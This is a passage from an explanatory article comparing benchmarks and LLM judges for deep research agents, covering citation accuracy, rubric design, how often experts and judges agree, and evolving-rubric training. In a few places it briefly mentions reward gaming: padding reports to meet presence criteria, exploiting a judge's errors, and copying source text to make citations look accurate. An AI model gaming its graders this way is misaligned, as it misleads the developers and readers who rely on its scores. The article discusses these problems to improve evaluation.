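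An agent can do well on effective citations and badly on citation accuracy, or the reverse. In 2025, Google's agent had 111.2 effective citations per task with an accuracy of 81.4%, while Perplexity's had 31.3 with an accuracy of 90.2%. Dividing effective citations by accuracy gives the total number of pairs, which suggests that a typical Google report contained about 25 unsupported pairs and a typical Perplexity report about three. Someone collecting material for further work might prefer Google's report, while someone who planned to quote from the report without checking might prefer Perplexity's.

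Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search had the highest citation accuracy in the comparison, 94.0%. But its reports had little substance, with the lowest RACE score, 28.48, and fewer than ten effective citations per task.

Both measures use only the finished text. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) criticizes DeepResearch Bench for this, arguing that the final report doesn't adequately reflect how well the agent searched and reasoned.

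### Criteria from experts and requests from users

In RACE, the model that scores a report also writes the criteria. For ResearchRubrics, released in 2025, experts instead wrote both the requests and the rubrics from scratch, according to Wang and colleagues. An expert can include a point that no existing report mentions, such as a known flaw in the best-known study of a subject. The drawback is that each new field requires finding and paying new experts.

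Expert criteria still need a judge to apply them. Wang and colleagues list a macro-F1 of 0.73 for agreement between the LLM judge and people on ResearchRubrics. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for each possible verdict, so rare verdicts count as much as common ones, and 1 means perfect agreement. Judges agreed with people better when they could only choose between "met" and "not met" than when they could give partial credit. *DRBench Pro* found the same pattern with three other judges.

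DRACO, a benchmark from Perplexity, has 100 tasks drawn from requests that people made to the company's own product. These are closer to real use than the tasks in DeepResearch Bench, where real queries only set the mix of topics. Perplexity's agent led the first results. It may have been the best agent, but the tasks may also have favored it, because people tend to bring a product the requests it handles well and the company has had many chances to improve its agent on them.

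### How much of a subject a report covers

*DRBench Pro*, from October 2026, takes its criteria from links between Wikipedia articles. Its builders chose two starting articles in each of 24 fields and followed links up to three steps from each. They kept 50 links from each starting article and at most five from each later article, with Claude Opus 4.8 choosing which to keep. Each link became a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relationship between the two linked subjects.

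Each task uses ten of the 50 branches that leave the starting article, and all the links below them. Each branch has up to 1 + 5 + 25 = 31 links, so a task can have up to 310 criteria. The 144 tasks have 44,102 criteria in total, or about 306 each. Claude Opus 4.8 also wrote a general request for each task and was told not to list the hidden topics in it. The agent sees only this request.

*DRBench Pro* scores breadth and depth separately, because a plain count of the criteria met can give very different reports the same score. For example, two reports might each meet 60 of 310 criteria, or about 19%. One covers the first link and the five below it in every branch, while the other covers nearly everything in two branches and nothing in the other eight. The first scores higher for breadth, because each branch has equal weight, and the second scores higher for depth, because its longest chains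 of related facts count most. A detail earns only part of the credit if the report leaves out the link that connects it to the subject.

The overall score for a task is the geometric mean of breadth and depth, √(breadth × depth). A report with a breadth of 0.8 and a depth of 0.2 gets √0.16 = 0.4, while an ordinary average would give it 0.5. A high score on one measure therefore makes up less for a very low score on the other.

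Claude Opus 5 led the 16 agents with 57.04%, followed by Grok 4.5 with 50.98% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research with 49.45%. The lowest score was 32.00%. OpenAI built o3 Deep Research, a dedicated research product, on an older model, but it scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol with ordinary web search.

Qwen3.8 Max scored 36.53% with its own web search and 47.94% in a research program that the builders supplied. That program breaks the work into steps, which may help, but it also searches only a stored copy of Wikipedia. All the criteria come from Wikipedia, so an agent that reads nothing else may have an advantage. A model that relied on medical journals could write the dermatologist a better report and still get a lower score.

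The builders compared their scores with human judgments of whole reports and of single criteria. Three experts rated 72 reports on 12 tasks. Within each task, the builders calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 when the experts and the metric put the reports in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Averaged across tasks, the correlation was 0.833 for overall quality, 0.777 for breadth and 0.813 for depth. A plain count of criteria reached only 0.597 for overall quality, so the tree structure seems to capture something that experts value. For single criteria, the judge's verdicts agreed with human labels on 12 reports with a macro-F1 of 0.893.

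The criteria are less certain than these figures suggest. Good agreement on whether a report mentions a relationship doesn't show that a good report needs to mention it. The builders also reviewed all 144 requests by hand and rated every one as valuable research, but that rating doesn't cover the hundreds of hidden criteria behind each request.

### Report tasks grown from simple questions

Wang and colleagues drew their criteria from GPT-5.5's own research. They expanded each simple question until its map of research steps stayed the same for two rounds in a row, then kept the 500 tasks with the most steps. In a sample, the average score on short versions of the tasks fell from about 0.93 after the first round to about 0.29 after the last, so the method makes the tasks harder.

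The map also determines the weights. Final conclusions start with equal weight, and each step passes its weight back in equal parts to the steps it directly depends on. The weights are then scaled to add up to one. Suppose the dermatologist's question had two conclusions. The first, about whether infection is more common in people with acne, depends on studies of infection rates. The second, about whether testing is worthwhile, depends on those studies and on treatment trials.

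| Step | Weight before scaling | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Find studies of infection rates | 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Find treatment trials | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Conclude whether infection is more common | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Conclude whether testing is worthwhile | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The infection-rate studies get the most weight because both conclusions depend on them. A report that described all the evidence correctly but drew neither conclusion would score 0.5. The real tasks are similar, with an average of 0.52 of the marks for evidence and 0.48 for analysis.

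Each task comes in three forms with the same criteria: a detailed request that mentions what to analyze, a short everyday question, and a title alone. GPT-5.6 Terra scored highest on the detailed requests, with 0.86. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored highest on the short questions, with 0.68 to GPT-5.6 Terra's 0.67, and on the titles, with 0.73. Across the ten models, scores were about 0.16 lower on the short questions than on the detailed requests, so part of a high score on a detailed request reflects planning that its writer had already done. The dermatologist's request is closer to the short form.

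Wang and colleagues also ran every model without search tools. Scores fell by an average of 0.14, which they interpret as a sign that the tasks need information models rarely remember. But GPT-5.6 Terra still scored 0.68 on the detailed requests and 0.54 on the short questions, about four-fifths of its scores with search. As with BrowseComp, a model can earn much of its score from memory. This matters more in a report, because a reader can't check a remembered claim that has no source.

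Three researchers spent 182 hours reviewing 100 of the tasks and judged all 10,695 checkpoints in them reliable. The LLM judge's scores correlated at about 0.9 with human ratings, and its verdicts on single checkpoints reached a macro-F1 of 0.856. That is higher than the 0.73 for ResearchRubrics, but the two figures come from different reports and criteria. Narrow factual checkpoints may be easier to judge than the broader points that experts write.

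### Builders and winners

On several of these benchmarks, the leading agent comes from the company that supplied part of the test. Google's model wrote the reference reports for DeepResearch Bench and judged the results, and Google's agent came first. Perplexity's agent led on DRACO. Claude Opus 4.8 built the tasks in *DRBench Pro*, where Claude Opus 5 leads. GPT-5.5 built the tasks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, and GPT-5.6 Terra leads on the detailed requests but not on the other two forms of request.

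This could be simply because benchmark builders choose a strong model for a difficult job, and the same company's next model is likely to be strong too. But models from one company may also select similar facts for a report. *DRBench Pro* tested this by having Kimi K2.6, a different company's model, remake ten tasks from the same starting articles.

| Model | Score on Claude's version | Score on Kimi's version |
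|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.84% | 40.20% |
| Grok 4.5 | 51.25% | 37.63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.65% | 34.21% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 44.09% | 25.84% |

The ranking stayed the same, but Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6. With only ten tasks, this is weak evidence of favoritism. The overall drop is clearer, since every model lost between 12 and 18 points when a different model wrote the test. A score of 57% therefore means that a report covers 57% of what one model selected, under one formula, rather than 57% of what matters about the subject.

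### Faults behind a high score

An agent can score high on BrowseComp while relying on memory, and a report can score high despite faults that the scoring rules don't cover. The table shows whether each of four faults in the dermatologist's report would lower its score under each design.

| Fault | RACE | FACT | *DRBench Pro* | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A link leads to a page that doesn't support the sentence | no | yes | no | no |
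| A false sentence has no link | if the judge notices | no | no | if it contradicts a checkpoint |
| The most important study is missing | if the criteria or the reference include it | no | if it is among the Wikipedia links | if GPT-5.5 found it |
| The facts are right but the conclusion is wrong | perhaps, under insight | no | unlikely | if a checkpoint covers the conclusion |

RACE misses bad links because Du and colleagues remove the citation formatting before the judge reads the report. They did this because long citations distorted the judge's scores, and FACT covers the links separately. Readers therefore can't tell from the RACE ranking alone whether a report's sources are good.

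Rubrics written by experts, as in ResearchRubrics, can cover any of these faults that the expert anticipated. An expert who knows the *H. pylori* studies can require the right conclusion and name the study that a report must include. False sentences are much harder to anticipate, because an agent can invent any number of them.

*DRBench Pro* and the benchmark of Wang and colleagues both rely mainly on presence criteria, and neither subtracts points for padding. An agent could raise its score on both by adding every related fact it found. The dermatologist, who asked for a few pages, would then have to find the answer among all those facts.

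## How far experts and automated judges agree on reports

Most of these benchmarks include a figure for how well the LLM judge agrees with people. These figures come from meta-evaluations, studies that test a grading method, usually by comparing its scores with those of human experts. But experts are an imperfect standard, because they often disagree about which of two reports is better and they miss errors.

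### Five experts and six systems

ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark from the Allen Institute for AI for reports on computer science. Its test set has 100 questions from real users, and another 100 questions serve for development. Gemini 2.5 Flash judges each report, and the final score is the average of four metrics:

- Answer recall is the share of the points on the question's rubric that the report covers.
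- Answer relevance is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- Citation precision is the share of citations that fully or partly support their claims.
- Citation recall is the share of claims that their citations fully support.

The answer relevance metric penalizes padding, but *DRBench Pro* does not. The builders added the metric because agents in their early tests strayed off topic more often than they made things up.

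*Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) compared the judge with five experts, four with doctorates and one with a master's degree. The experts worked in three settings.

| Setting | Questions | What the experts did | Pairs of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 200 from the benchmark, assigned at random | Ranked three reports by overall preference | 600 |
| Near-expert | 20 from the benchmark, which the experts picked as close to their fields | Rated three reports on the four metrics, then ranked them | 60 |
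| Deep-expert | 25 that the experts wrote on topics they knew intimately | Rated three reports on the four metrics, then ranked them | 75 |

The reports came from six systems, including OpenAI's agent, Perplexity and two of the institute's own. Experts took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports, or 90 minutes with the ratings. Each ranking produces three pairs, and in each pair one report wins or the two tie. The judge gives numerical scores, so Hwang and colleagues counted close scores as ties, choosing the cutoff that produced about as many ties as the experts did.

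In the random setting, two experts ranked every set of reports. They gave the same verdict on only 55.0% of pairs, and the judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%. When the two experts agreed, the judge gave the same verdict 62.4% of the time. All three figures are above chance, since guessing among three possible verdicts would produce agreement on roughly a third of pairs.

Many of those disagreements seem to be between a tie and a win rather than between opposite preferences. Hwang and colleagues report that giving these cases half credit raises agreement between experts to 82.9%. That can't be quite right, because half credit for all of the 45% of cases where experts disagreed would raise agreement only to 77.5%. They must have given more credit than they describe.

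### Ranking systems and judging single reports

A developer often wants to know which system is better overall, and averaging over many questions makes that easier to judge. Hwang and colleagues measured agreement on rankings with Kendall's tau. Without ties, it is:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

The judge's and experts' rankings of the six systems had a tau of 0.40, meaning they agreed on the order of roughly 70% of the pairs of systems. On single questions, tau was only 0.25. A judge that compares systems reasonably well may therefore be poor at telling which of two individual reports is better.

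Averaging cancels random errors but not a consistent bias. The judge ranked Elicit, a research assistant for scientific literature, second of the six systems, while the experts ranked it fifth. Without Elicit, the correlation across systems rose from 0.40 to 0.70, and to 1.00 on the pairs where the experts agreed. Hwang and colleagues showed all reports in one format to hide which system wrote them, and they suspect this made Elicit's reports look worse than intended.

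That may be true, but they removed Elicit after seeing that it caused trouble. The remaining five systems form only ten pairs, so a perfect correlation means only that the judge ordered those ten pairs correctly. Someone who tests a new system with this judge cannot know in advance whether it will cause the same trouble as Elicit.

Agreement also depends heavily on which systems a study compares:

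| Systems compared | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| The two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| The three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three far apart in quality | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| The best and the worst | 73.1% | 83.7% |

A benchmark's builders could therefore report 43% or 84% agreement for the same judge, depending on which systems they include. Including some weak systems can produce a high figure, but the figure is then weak evidence of agreement on the top systems, where scores are close and people care most about the order. Replacing the judge made less difference. With other models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, agreement on all six systems stayed between 51.5% and 57.1%. These models date from 2025, so newer judges may do better.

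The experts' overall preferences were also a poor test of the individual metrics. In the near-expert setting, the judge's answer recall matched those preferences on only 25.0% of pairs, but it matched the experts' own ratings of recall on 58.3%. An expert may agree that one report covers more and still prefer the other. One expert's preferences mostly followed their own ratings of relevance and recall, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. So some of the disagreement is about what matters in a report, which a more accurate judge wouldn't resolve.

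The judge was also lenient about citations. In a follow-up, 15 researchers checked 80 claims that the judge had assessed. They agreed with the judge 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge had accepted a claim that the researcher rejected.

### Experts on their own subjects

The judge agreed with near-experts' overall preferences on 65.0% of pairs and with deep experts' on 57.3%, while tau fell from 0.50 to 0.25. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can imitate a general researcher in the field but not someone who knows the exact topic.

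The conclusion is plausible, but these numbers only weakly support it. They correspond to 39 of 60 pairs and 43 of 75, and the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, slightly more than the difference. The settings also differed in other ways. The deep experts wrote the questions, a fifth annotator who specialized in mathematics joined them, and another system replaced Elicit. On answer relevance, agreement rose instead, from 43.3% for near-experts to 54.7% for deep experts.

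A second follow-up gives better evidence that expertise matters. Hwang and colleagues took 151 passages on which the judge and an expert had disagreed about relevance and showed the expert the judge's answer, with its reasoning where available. The expert could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and deep experts both kept their own answer only 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts were more likely to switch and deep experts were more likely to call the difference subjective.

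Whether experts or near-experts are the better standard depends on who will read the report. A dermatologist who has never studied *H. pylori* resembles a near-expert. Someone who runs trials on the infection would notice other things, and an automated judge that agrees with near-experts might still miss them.

### Detailed criteria and expert guidance

More precise instructions about what to look for may make judges more consistent. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 50 report tasks adapted from questions in Humanity's Last Exam, with the mix of topics matched to what users asked an in-house research system. For each task, a specialist studied the exam question, its answer and the reasoning behind it, then wrote a request for a report on the same concepts, removing anything that revealed the answer. A second specialist reviewed the result. For example, a question about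 which product a chemical reaction yields might become a request to compare the mechanisms that compete in such reactions.

The judge scores every report from 1 to 10 on the same 101 items. For each task, it also gets guidance from the specialist, a list of checkable statements about what an adequate report should contain. Han and colleagues added these parts one at a time and had five models judge 45 reports at each stage. Two experts also rated each report.

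| What the judge received | Agreement between judge models | Correlation with experts | Pairs ordered as by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A request for an overall judgment | 0.46 | 0.63 | 68% |
| Broad dimensions of quality as well | 0.32 | 0.66 | 77% |
| The 101 detailed items as well | 0.33 | 0.64 | 76% |
| Guidance for the task as well | 0.55 | 0.73 | 84% |

The first column of figures is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Judges with the detailed rubric agreed with each other less than judges with no criteria. Agreement fell when Han and colleagues introduced the broad dimensions, and hardly changed when they split these into 101 items. But the dimensions also brought the judges' ordering of pairs closer to the experts', so agreement among judges is a poor substitute for a comparison with people. Judges without criteria may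 agree only because they share a first impression, for instance of how polished a report looks.

Guidance improved all three measures. The people who wrote it knew the answer to the original question, so it gives the judge part of an answer key. The judges that Fox and colleagues tested also did better with a list of facts to look for. But one specialist has to write the guidance for each task and another has to review it, so it isn't available for a new request from a user.

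Even with detailed quality criteria, a judge may learn little about whether evidence supports a report. *DEER* measures evidence separately, with a module that checks claims against the pages the report cites. With web search, GPT-5.2's score for information integrity rose from 2.11 to 5.57, while its score for analytical soundness fell slightly, from 6.21 to 6.05.

### Experts as fact-checkers

Checking facts should depend less on taste than ranking reports does. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested how well specialists check facts. The team recruited PhD students in fields such as public health and control theory. Each student wrote research questions on a subject they had published on as first author, and deep research agents wrote reports in response. The students then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The team selected about 40 claims from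 each report, favoring those that were important or that an automated checker had doubted. The students had to decide whether the wider literature supported each claim, which is harder than deciding whether the cited page does.

Among these claims, the team hid some whose answers it already knew. It made unsupported claims by altering real sentences from the reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. For supported claims, it chose narrow, cited statements that a language model and a person had both checked against the source. The students knew about the hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When they later saw how the claims had been made, they agreed with 99.3% of the team's answers.

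Working alone, the specialists got 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Huang and colleagues then had them revise their answers through a procedure called audit-then-score. An agent checks the same claims and submits evidence wherever it disagrees with the current answer. The specialist decides whose argument is stronger and changes the answer if the agent has the better case. The agent is then scored against the revised answers. The unaided work counts as the first of four rounds.

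| Round | Agent whose verdicts the experts audited | Experts' accuracy on hidden claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% |

The mix of hidden claims makes these percentages hard to interpret. Huang and colleagues aimed for one supported claim for every four unsupported ones, and the test set had 23 supported and 120 unsupported. Someone who marked every claim "unsupported" without reading it would score 120 ÷ 143, or about 84%, which is higher than the specialists scored either on their own or after the first audit.

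The specialists had good reason not to answer that way, because only 27% of the other claims in the test set were unsupported. But becoming more suspicious would alone raise their score. Overall accuracy doesn't show how much of the improvement came from greater suspicion, or how often the specialists rejected sound claims.

The specialists missed at least 27% of the planted errors, and perhaps as many as 47%, in reports they had chosen on their own subjects. Their score of 60.8% is 87 correct answers out of 143. At most 23 of those answers were on supported claims, so the specialists caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 false ones.

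### Better judgment or deference to better agents

The improvement could also come from copying the agent. For the first audit, Huang and colleagues give the share of hidden claims on which the expert and the agent were each right beforehand, and whether the expert was right afterward. The shares correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Before the audit | Claims | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
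| Expert and agent both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the agent right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |
| Total | 143 | 115 |

The agent was right on 104 claims, or 72.7%. Experts who always copied it would have improved from 60.8% to 72.7%, while the real experts reached 80.4%. By this measure, copying the agent could have produced about 12 of the 20 points gained in the first audit, and the other 8 required judgment. When the expert and the agent disagreed, the expert's final answer was right 51 times out of 63. That is good evidence that people can judge between two arguments even when they struggle to check a claim from scratch.

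However, they corrected none of the 16 claims that both they and the agent had wrong. Huang and colleagues saw a similar limit when agents audited each other. A weak agent auditing a strong one did about as well as the reverse, which suggests that the evidence the two had found mattered more than the auditor's skill.

The causes of the gains in the later audits are harder to separate. The agents were stronger, so copying their answers would have helped the experts more. The experts were also seeing the same claims for the third and fourth time, and no comparison group rechecked its answers without an agent. Some of the rise to 90.9% may therefore come from rechecking alone.

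The procedure may also have favored DeepFact-Eval, the team's own checker, because the experts read its arguments in two of the rounds before settling the benchmark's answers. With GPT-4.1, DeepFact-Eval scores 83.4% on the finished benchmark, compared with 69.1% for the best rival.

A check on an older dataset, ExpertQA, avoids part of this problem. DeepFact-Eval's verdicts differed from 90 of the 200 ExpertQA labels the team sampled. Experts rechecked 30 of the disputed claims without seeing either verdict, and agreed with DeepFact-Eval on 28. They could use search engines and language models, so their verdicts weren't fully independent of the technology under test. Still, the result suggests that when a judge's verdict differs from an expert's first answer about a fact, the expert is often wrong.

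### Why agreement runs from 50% to 97%

Published figures for agreement between automated judges and people vary widely. Hwang and colleagues list a figure of 50% for OpenScholar, a benchmark of scientific questions, while Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) report 97.5% in *A Tale of Two Graphs*. Much of the variation comes from what the studies asked people to do.

| Study | What people did | Agreement with the judge | Agreement between people |
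|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Ranked reports, with ties allowed | 51.6% | 55.0% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Picked the better of two reports | 68% | 58% |
| Du and colleagues (RACE) | Rated reports | 71.3% | 68.4% |
| Han and colleagues | Rated reports | 84% | 79% |
| Shi and colleagues | Said whether the judge's scores were reasonable | 97.5% | 88.6% unanimous |

Shi and colleagues tested whether they could trust the judge that had scored their own research agent. For each of ten reports, five annotators with research experience read the report, the reference report, and the judge's scores and reasoning. They marked each of the 254 scores, one per criterion, as reasonable or unreasonable together with its reasoning. Of the 1,270 responses, 1,238 were "reasonable".

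Du and colleagues found much lower agreement for the same scoring method, RACE, although with a different judge model. A person can find a score reasonable even if they would have given a different one. If a judge gives two reports 7 and 8 for insight, an annotator who would have given them 8 and 7 might still accept both scores. The annotator would then agree completely with the judge's scores while preferring the report the judge scored lower.

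Seeing the judge's reasoning also influences people. In the follow-up by Hwang and colleagues, experts who had disagreed with the judge stood by their own answer only about 16% of the time after reviewing the judge's. If a judge and an expert disagreed on half of all items, and the expert rejected the judge's answer in 16% of those cases, the judge would still look acceptable on 1 − 0.5 × 0.16 = 92% of items, even though an independent comparison would show only 50% agreement. The 97.5% figure is therefore good evidence that the judge seldom writes something indefensible, but weak evidence of whether it picks the better report.

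*The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter design. Fifty people with graduate degrees and relevant expertise each compared one pair of reports without knowing which method had produced them, and five people judged each of the ten pairs. The automated judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. It agreed with the majority of experts on eight of the ten pairs.

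A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are. Suppose five experts split three to two on every pair of reports, and the judge always sides with the three. The judge then agrees with 60% of the experts. But only four of the ten possible pairings of experts agree, so the experts agree with each other 40% of the time. A judge that predicts the more popular choice will look better than a typical expert whether or not that choice is right. The same arithmetic could explain why RACE and the judges in *DEER* also had higher agreement than the experts.

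The 58% agreement between experts is close to chance, since random choices between two options would agree half the time. The 55.0% that Hwang and colleagues found may reflect more agreement beyond chance, because ties were a third option. Ten pairs is also a small sample, and the 95% confidence interval for the judge's 68% runs from 54% to 80%. The reports described automated machine-learning experiments, so the result may not apply to reports based on web research.

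Automated judges and people usually agree more easily on narrower questions. *DRBench Pro*'s macro-F1 of 0.893, for example, measures agreement on whether a report covers a specific relationship. None of these studies covers reports from an agent that is being trained on the judge's scores and so can be rewarded for exploiting the judge's errors.

### Copied reports as confirmation

Comparing verdicts also doesn't show how a judge weighs evidence. A report may cite three news sites that all support a claim but copied it from the same press release. A careful reader would count them as one source. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) tested whether LLM judges do the same.

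The judges assessed false claims about invented people, so they couldn't rely on what they already knew. Each claim came with short news reports from invented outlets. The table shows how often each judge accepted 80 such claims as true.

| Judge | One report | Three identical copies | Three differently worded reports | Three identical copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
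| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

Without any report, the judges accepted almost none of the claims. Llama 3.2 and phi4, the two small models, treated copies as strong confirmation, and telling them that the copies came from one wire story made no significant difference. The number of outlets also affected how many claims they accepted. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly every claim after a single report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

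The note had the clearest effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the model overcorrected. Three copies of one report provide about as much evidence as a single report, which the model had accepted 64% of the time, yet it accepted none of the claims that came with the note. When it could also answer "unsure", it gave that answer for every claim with the note, which is more sensible.

The experiment covers single claims, and the judges it tested are small or date from 2025, so it doesn't show how often a current judge makes this mistake on a full report. But near-copied articles are common. In a sample of 200,000 news articles, Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet, and they consider this a lower bound.

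A grader could remove the copies before the judge sees them. In a test that inserted claims into real articles, phi4 accepted between 57% and 67% of copied lies, but only 9% when it was shown just one report from each group of copies. Reworded copies are harder to find. A program that compared wording caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 articles that three language models had rewritten. Comparing the names in two articles caught most of the machine rewrites, but only 17% of the real articles that drew on the same source.

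## Training agents on answers and on reports

An LLM judge that often picks the worse of two reports of similar quality may still be useful for training, because its random errors partly cancel out over thousands of graded attempts, though its biases do not. Developers can instead train agents on tasks with fixed answers, where the reward is more reliable, and hope that the skills carry over to reports.

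### From short answers to reports

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) compared an agent they had trained on reports with open agents trained mainly on short answers. The agents wrote reports for four benchmarks: ScholarQA-CS2, DeepResearch Bench, ResearchQA (academic questions from many fields) and HealthBench (health conversations). The comparison also included Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model with no research training, which wrote its answers from a single search.

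| Agent | Main training for research | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1-7B | Short answers | 14.9 |
| WebThinker-32B | Short answers | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-8B with simple retrieval | None | 36.5 |
| WebExplorer-8B | Short answers | 44.4 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch-30B | Short answers | 50.0 |
| DR Tulu-8B | Reports, after examples of both kinds | 65.6 |

Search-R1 scored less than half as much as Qwen3-8B, which had no research training. Missing citations don't explain the gap, because neither model gives citations and both lose the half of the ScholarQA-CS2 score that depends on them. The gap is also wide on ResearchQA, where Search-R1 scored 27.9 and Qwen3-8B 56.1. The base model may explain part of it, because Search-R1 started from Qwen2.5-7B, which is older and slightly smaller. The table has no result for Qwen2.5-7B without the short-answer training, so we can't tell from it whether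 the training made the model worse.

Some of these agents may write too little. WebThinker also has a report mode, in which a fixed program guides the same trained model through writing a long report. In this mode, its ScholarQA-CS2 answers became about 48 times as long, and its average score on the four benchmarks rose from 28.9 to 50.2. Its low score in ordinary mode therefore doesn't mean the model couldn't do the research.

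Tongyi DeepResearch, an open agent from Alibaba, is a clear counterexample to the idea that short-answer training ruins reports. It is larger than Qwen3-8B, but two other papers compare it with other models built on the same base, Qwen3-30B-A3B. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran Tongyi and the general-purpose version of Qwen3-30B-A3B in the same simple research loop. Tongyi scored 40.5 on DeepResearch Bench, and the general-purpose version 35.0. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained the base model on a mixture of checkable and open-ended tasks. The resulting agent scored 45.3 on DeepResearch Bench, but only 37.0% on BrowseComp, against Tongyi's 43.4%.

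These results suggest that some of the skill agents gain from training on answers carries over to reports, and that training on reports adds more. They don't isolate the effect of the reward, because Tongyi's developers also trained it to use tools over many steps, and the training data differed in many other ways.

Shao and colleagues ran a more controlled test during the first stage of DR Tulu's training, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate worked examples. They used about 10,000 examples of long answers and 6,000 of short ones, most of them written by GPT-5. Removing the long examples substantially lowered scores on all the report benchmarks. Removing the short ones lowered accuracy on short questions but hardly changed report scores. The short set's smaller size probably doesn't explain why removing it had so little effect on reports, because just 5% of the full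 mixture was enough for large gains on them. This test covered only imitation, and rewards could have a different effect.

### From reports back to short answers

In the second stage, Shao and colleagues trained DR Tulu with reinforcement learning on report tasks only. Its average accuracy on three short-answer benchmarks still rose from 58.0% to 61.3%.

| Short-answer benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
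|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 75.5% | 75.9% |
| 2Wiki | 66.5% | 68.9% |
| WebWalkerQA | 31.9% | 39.0% |

Most of the improvement is on WebWalkerQA, where an agent has to navigate a website. The other two gains could be chance, since a score of about 70% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The model had already learned from the worked examples to give short answers, which raised its average from 47.5% to 58.0%. So the experiment shows that training on reports can preserve and slightly improve this skill, but not that it can teach the skill from scratch.

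DR Tulu did badly on harder checkable tasks. Xie and colleagues tested it on Mind2Web 2, which has 120 tasks whose answers must satisfy many specific constraints and cite sources for them. DR Tulu completed 1.6% of the tasks, compared with 16.7% for Tongyi. This may be because DR Tulu learned to do short investigations. It averaged 4.3 tool calls per question on ScholarQA-CS2, while Tongyi averaged 23.

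Xie and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning substantially improved the reports of their own agent, QUEST, but slightly lowered its scores on GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam. The scores fell even though about three-quarters of the reinforcement learning tasks were checkable. The researchers suspect that learning to write readable reports weakened the model's general reasoning. Whether training on reports helps with short answers therefore seems to depend on the test and on the rest of the training.

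### Criteria that change during training

A fixed rubric has two weaknesses as a reward. Its writer may not know what a good report should contain, and the policy may develop faults that the writer didn't expect. Shao and colleagues address both with what they call evolving rubrics:

1. Before training, a program searches the web or a collection of papers for each question. A language model reads the results and writes an initial set of criteria, which stay in use throughout. For about 4,000 of the 9,000 questions, the team used existing rubrics instead.
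2. At each training step, the policy makes eight attempts at a question, with its own searches.
3. A language model reads all eight attempts, including what they found, along with the current criteria. It writes up to five new criteria that separate the better attempts from the worse ones. Positive criteria reward a strength or a newly found fact, and negative criteria penalize a fault, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate.
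4. An LLM judge scores each attempt on every criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1. The weighted total goes into the reward, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. A program deletes any added criterion on which all eight attempts scored the same. It ranks the others by the standard deviation of their scores and keeps at most five per question.

The model that writes the criteria has an advantage over the policy because it can compare eight investigations, while each attempt draws only on its own. If one attempt finds an important *H. pylori* study, the others can lose points for missing it. But if the initial search and all eight attempts miss the study, the rubric will probably miss it too.

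The last step follows from how GRPO works. A criterion that every attempt meets adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on the advantages. Here is how three invented criteria for the dermatologist's question would rank:

| Criterion | Attempts that match it | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what *H. pylori* is | 8 of 8 | 0 |
| Has a separate section on treatment trials | 4 of 8 | 0.50 |
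| Fault: recommends antibiotics without evidence | 1 of 8 | 0.33 |

The program deletes the first criterion and ranks the second above the third, although unsupported medical advice is a worse problem than a missing section. Standard deviation measures how much the attempts differ, regardless of how much the difference matters. The program also deletes a negative criterion once all the attempts avoid the fault, and if the fault returns, the model that writes criteria has to detect it again.

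Shao and colleagues illustrate the method by training a model repeatedly on one request for a survey of an AI technique. At first, the only criterion was that the response mention the first paper on the technique. Some responses contained irrelevant Python code, which this criterion couldn't penalize. With evolving rubrics, new negative criteria were added and the code became less common. The example used a single request and a model without search tools, so it shows how the method can work but not how often it helps.

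### How much the rubrics contribute

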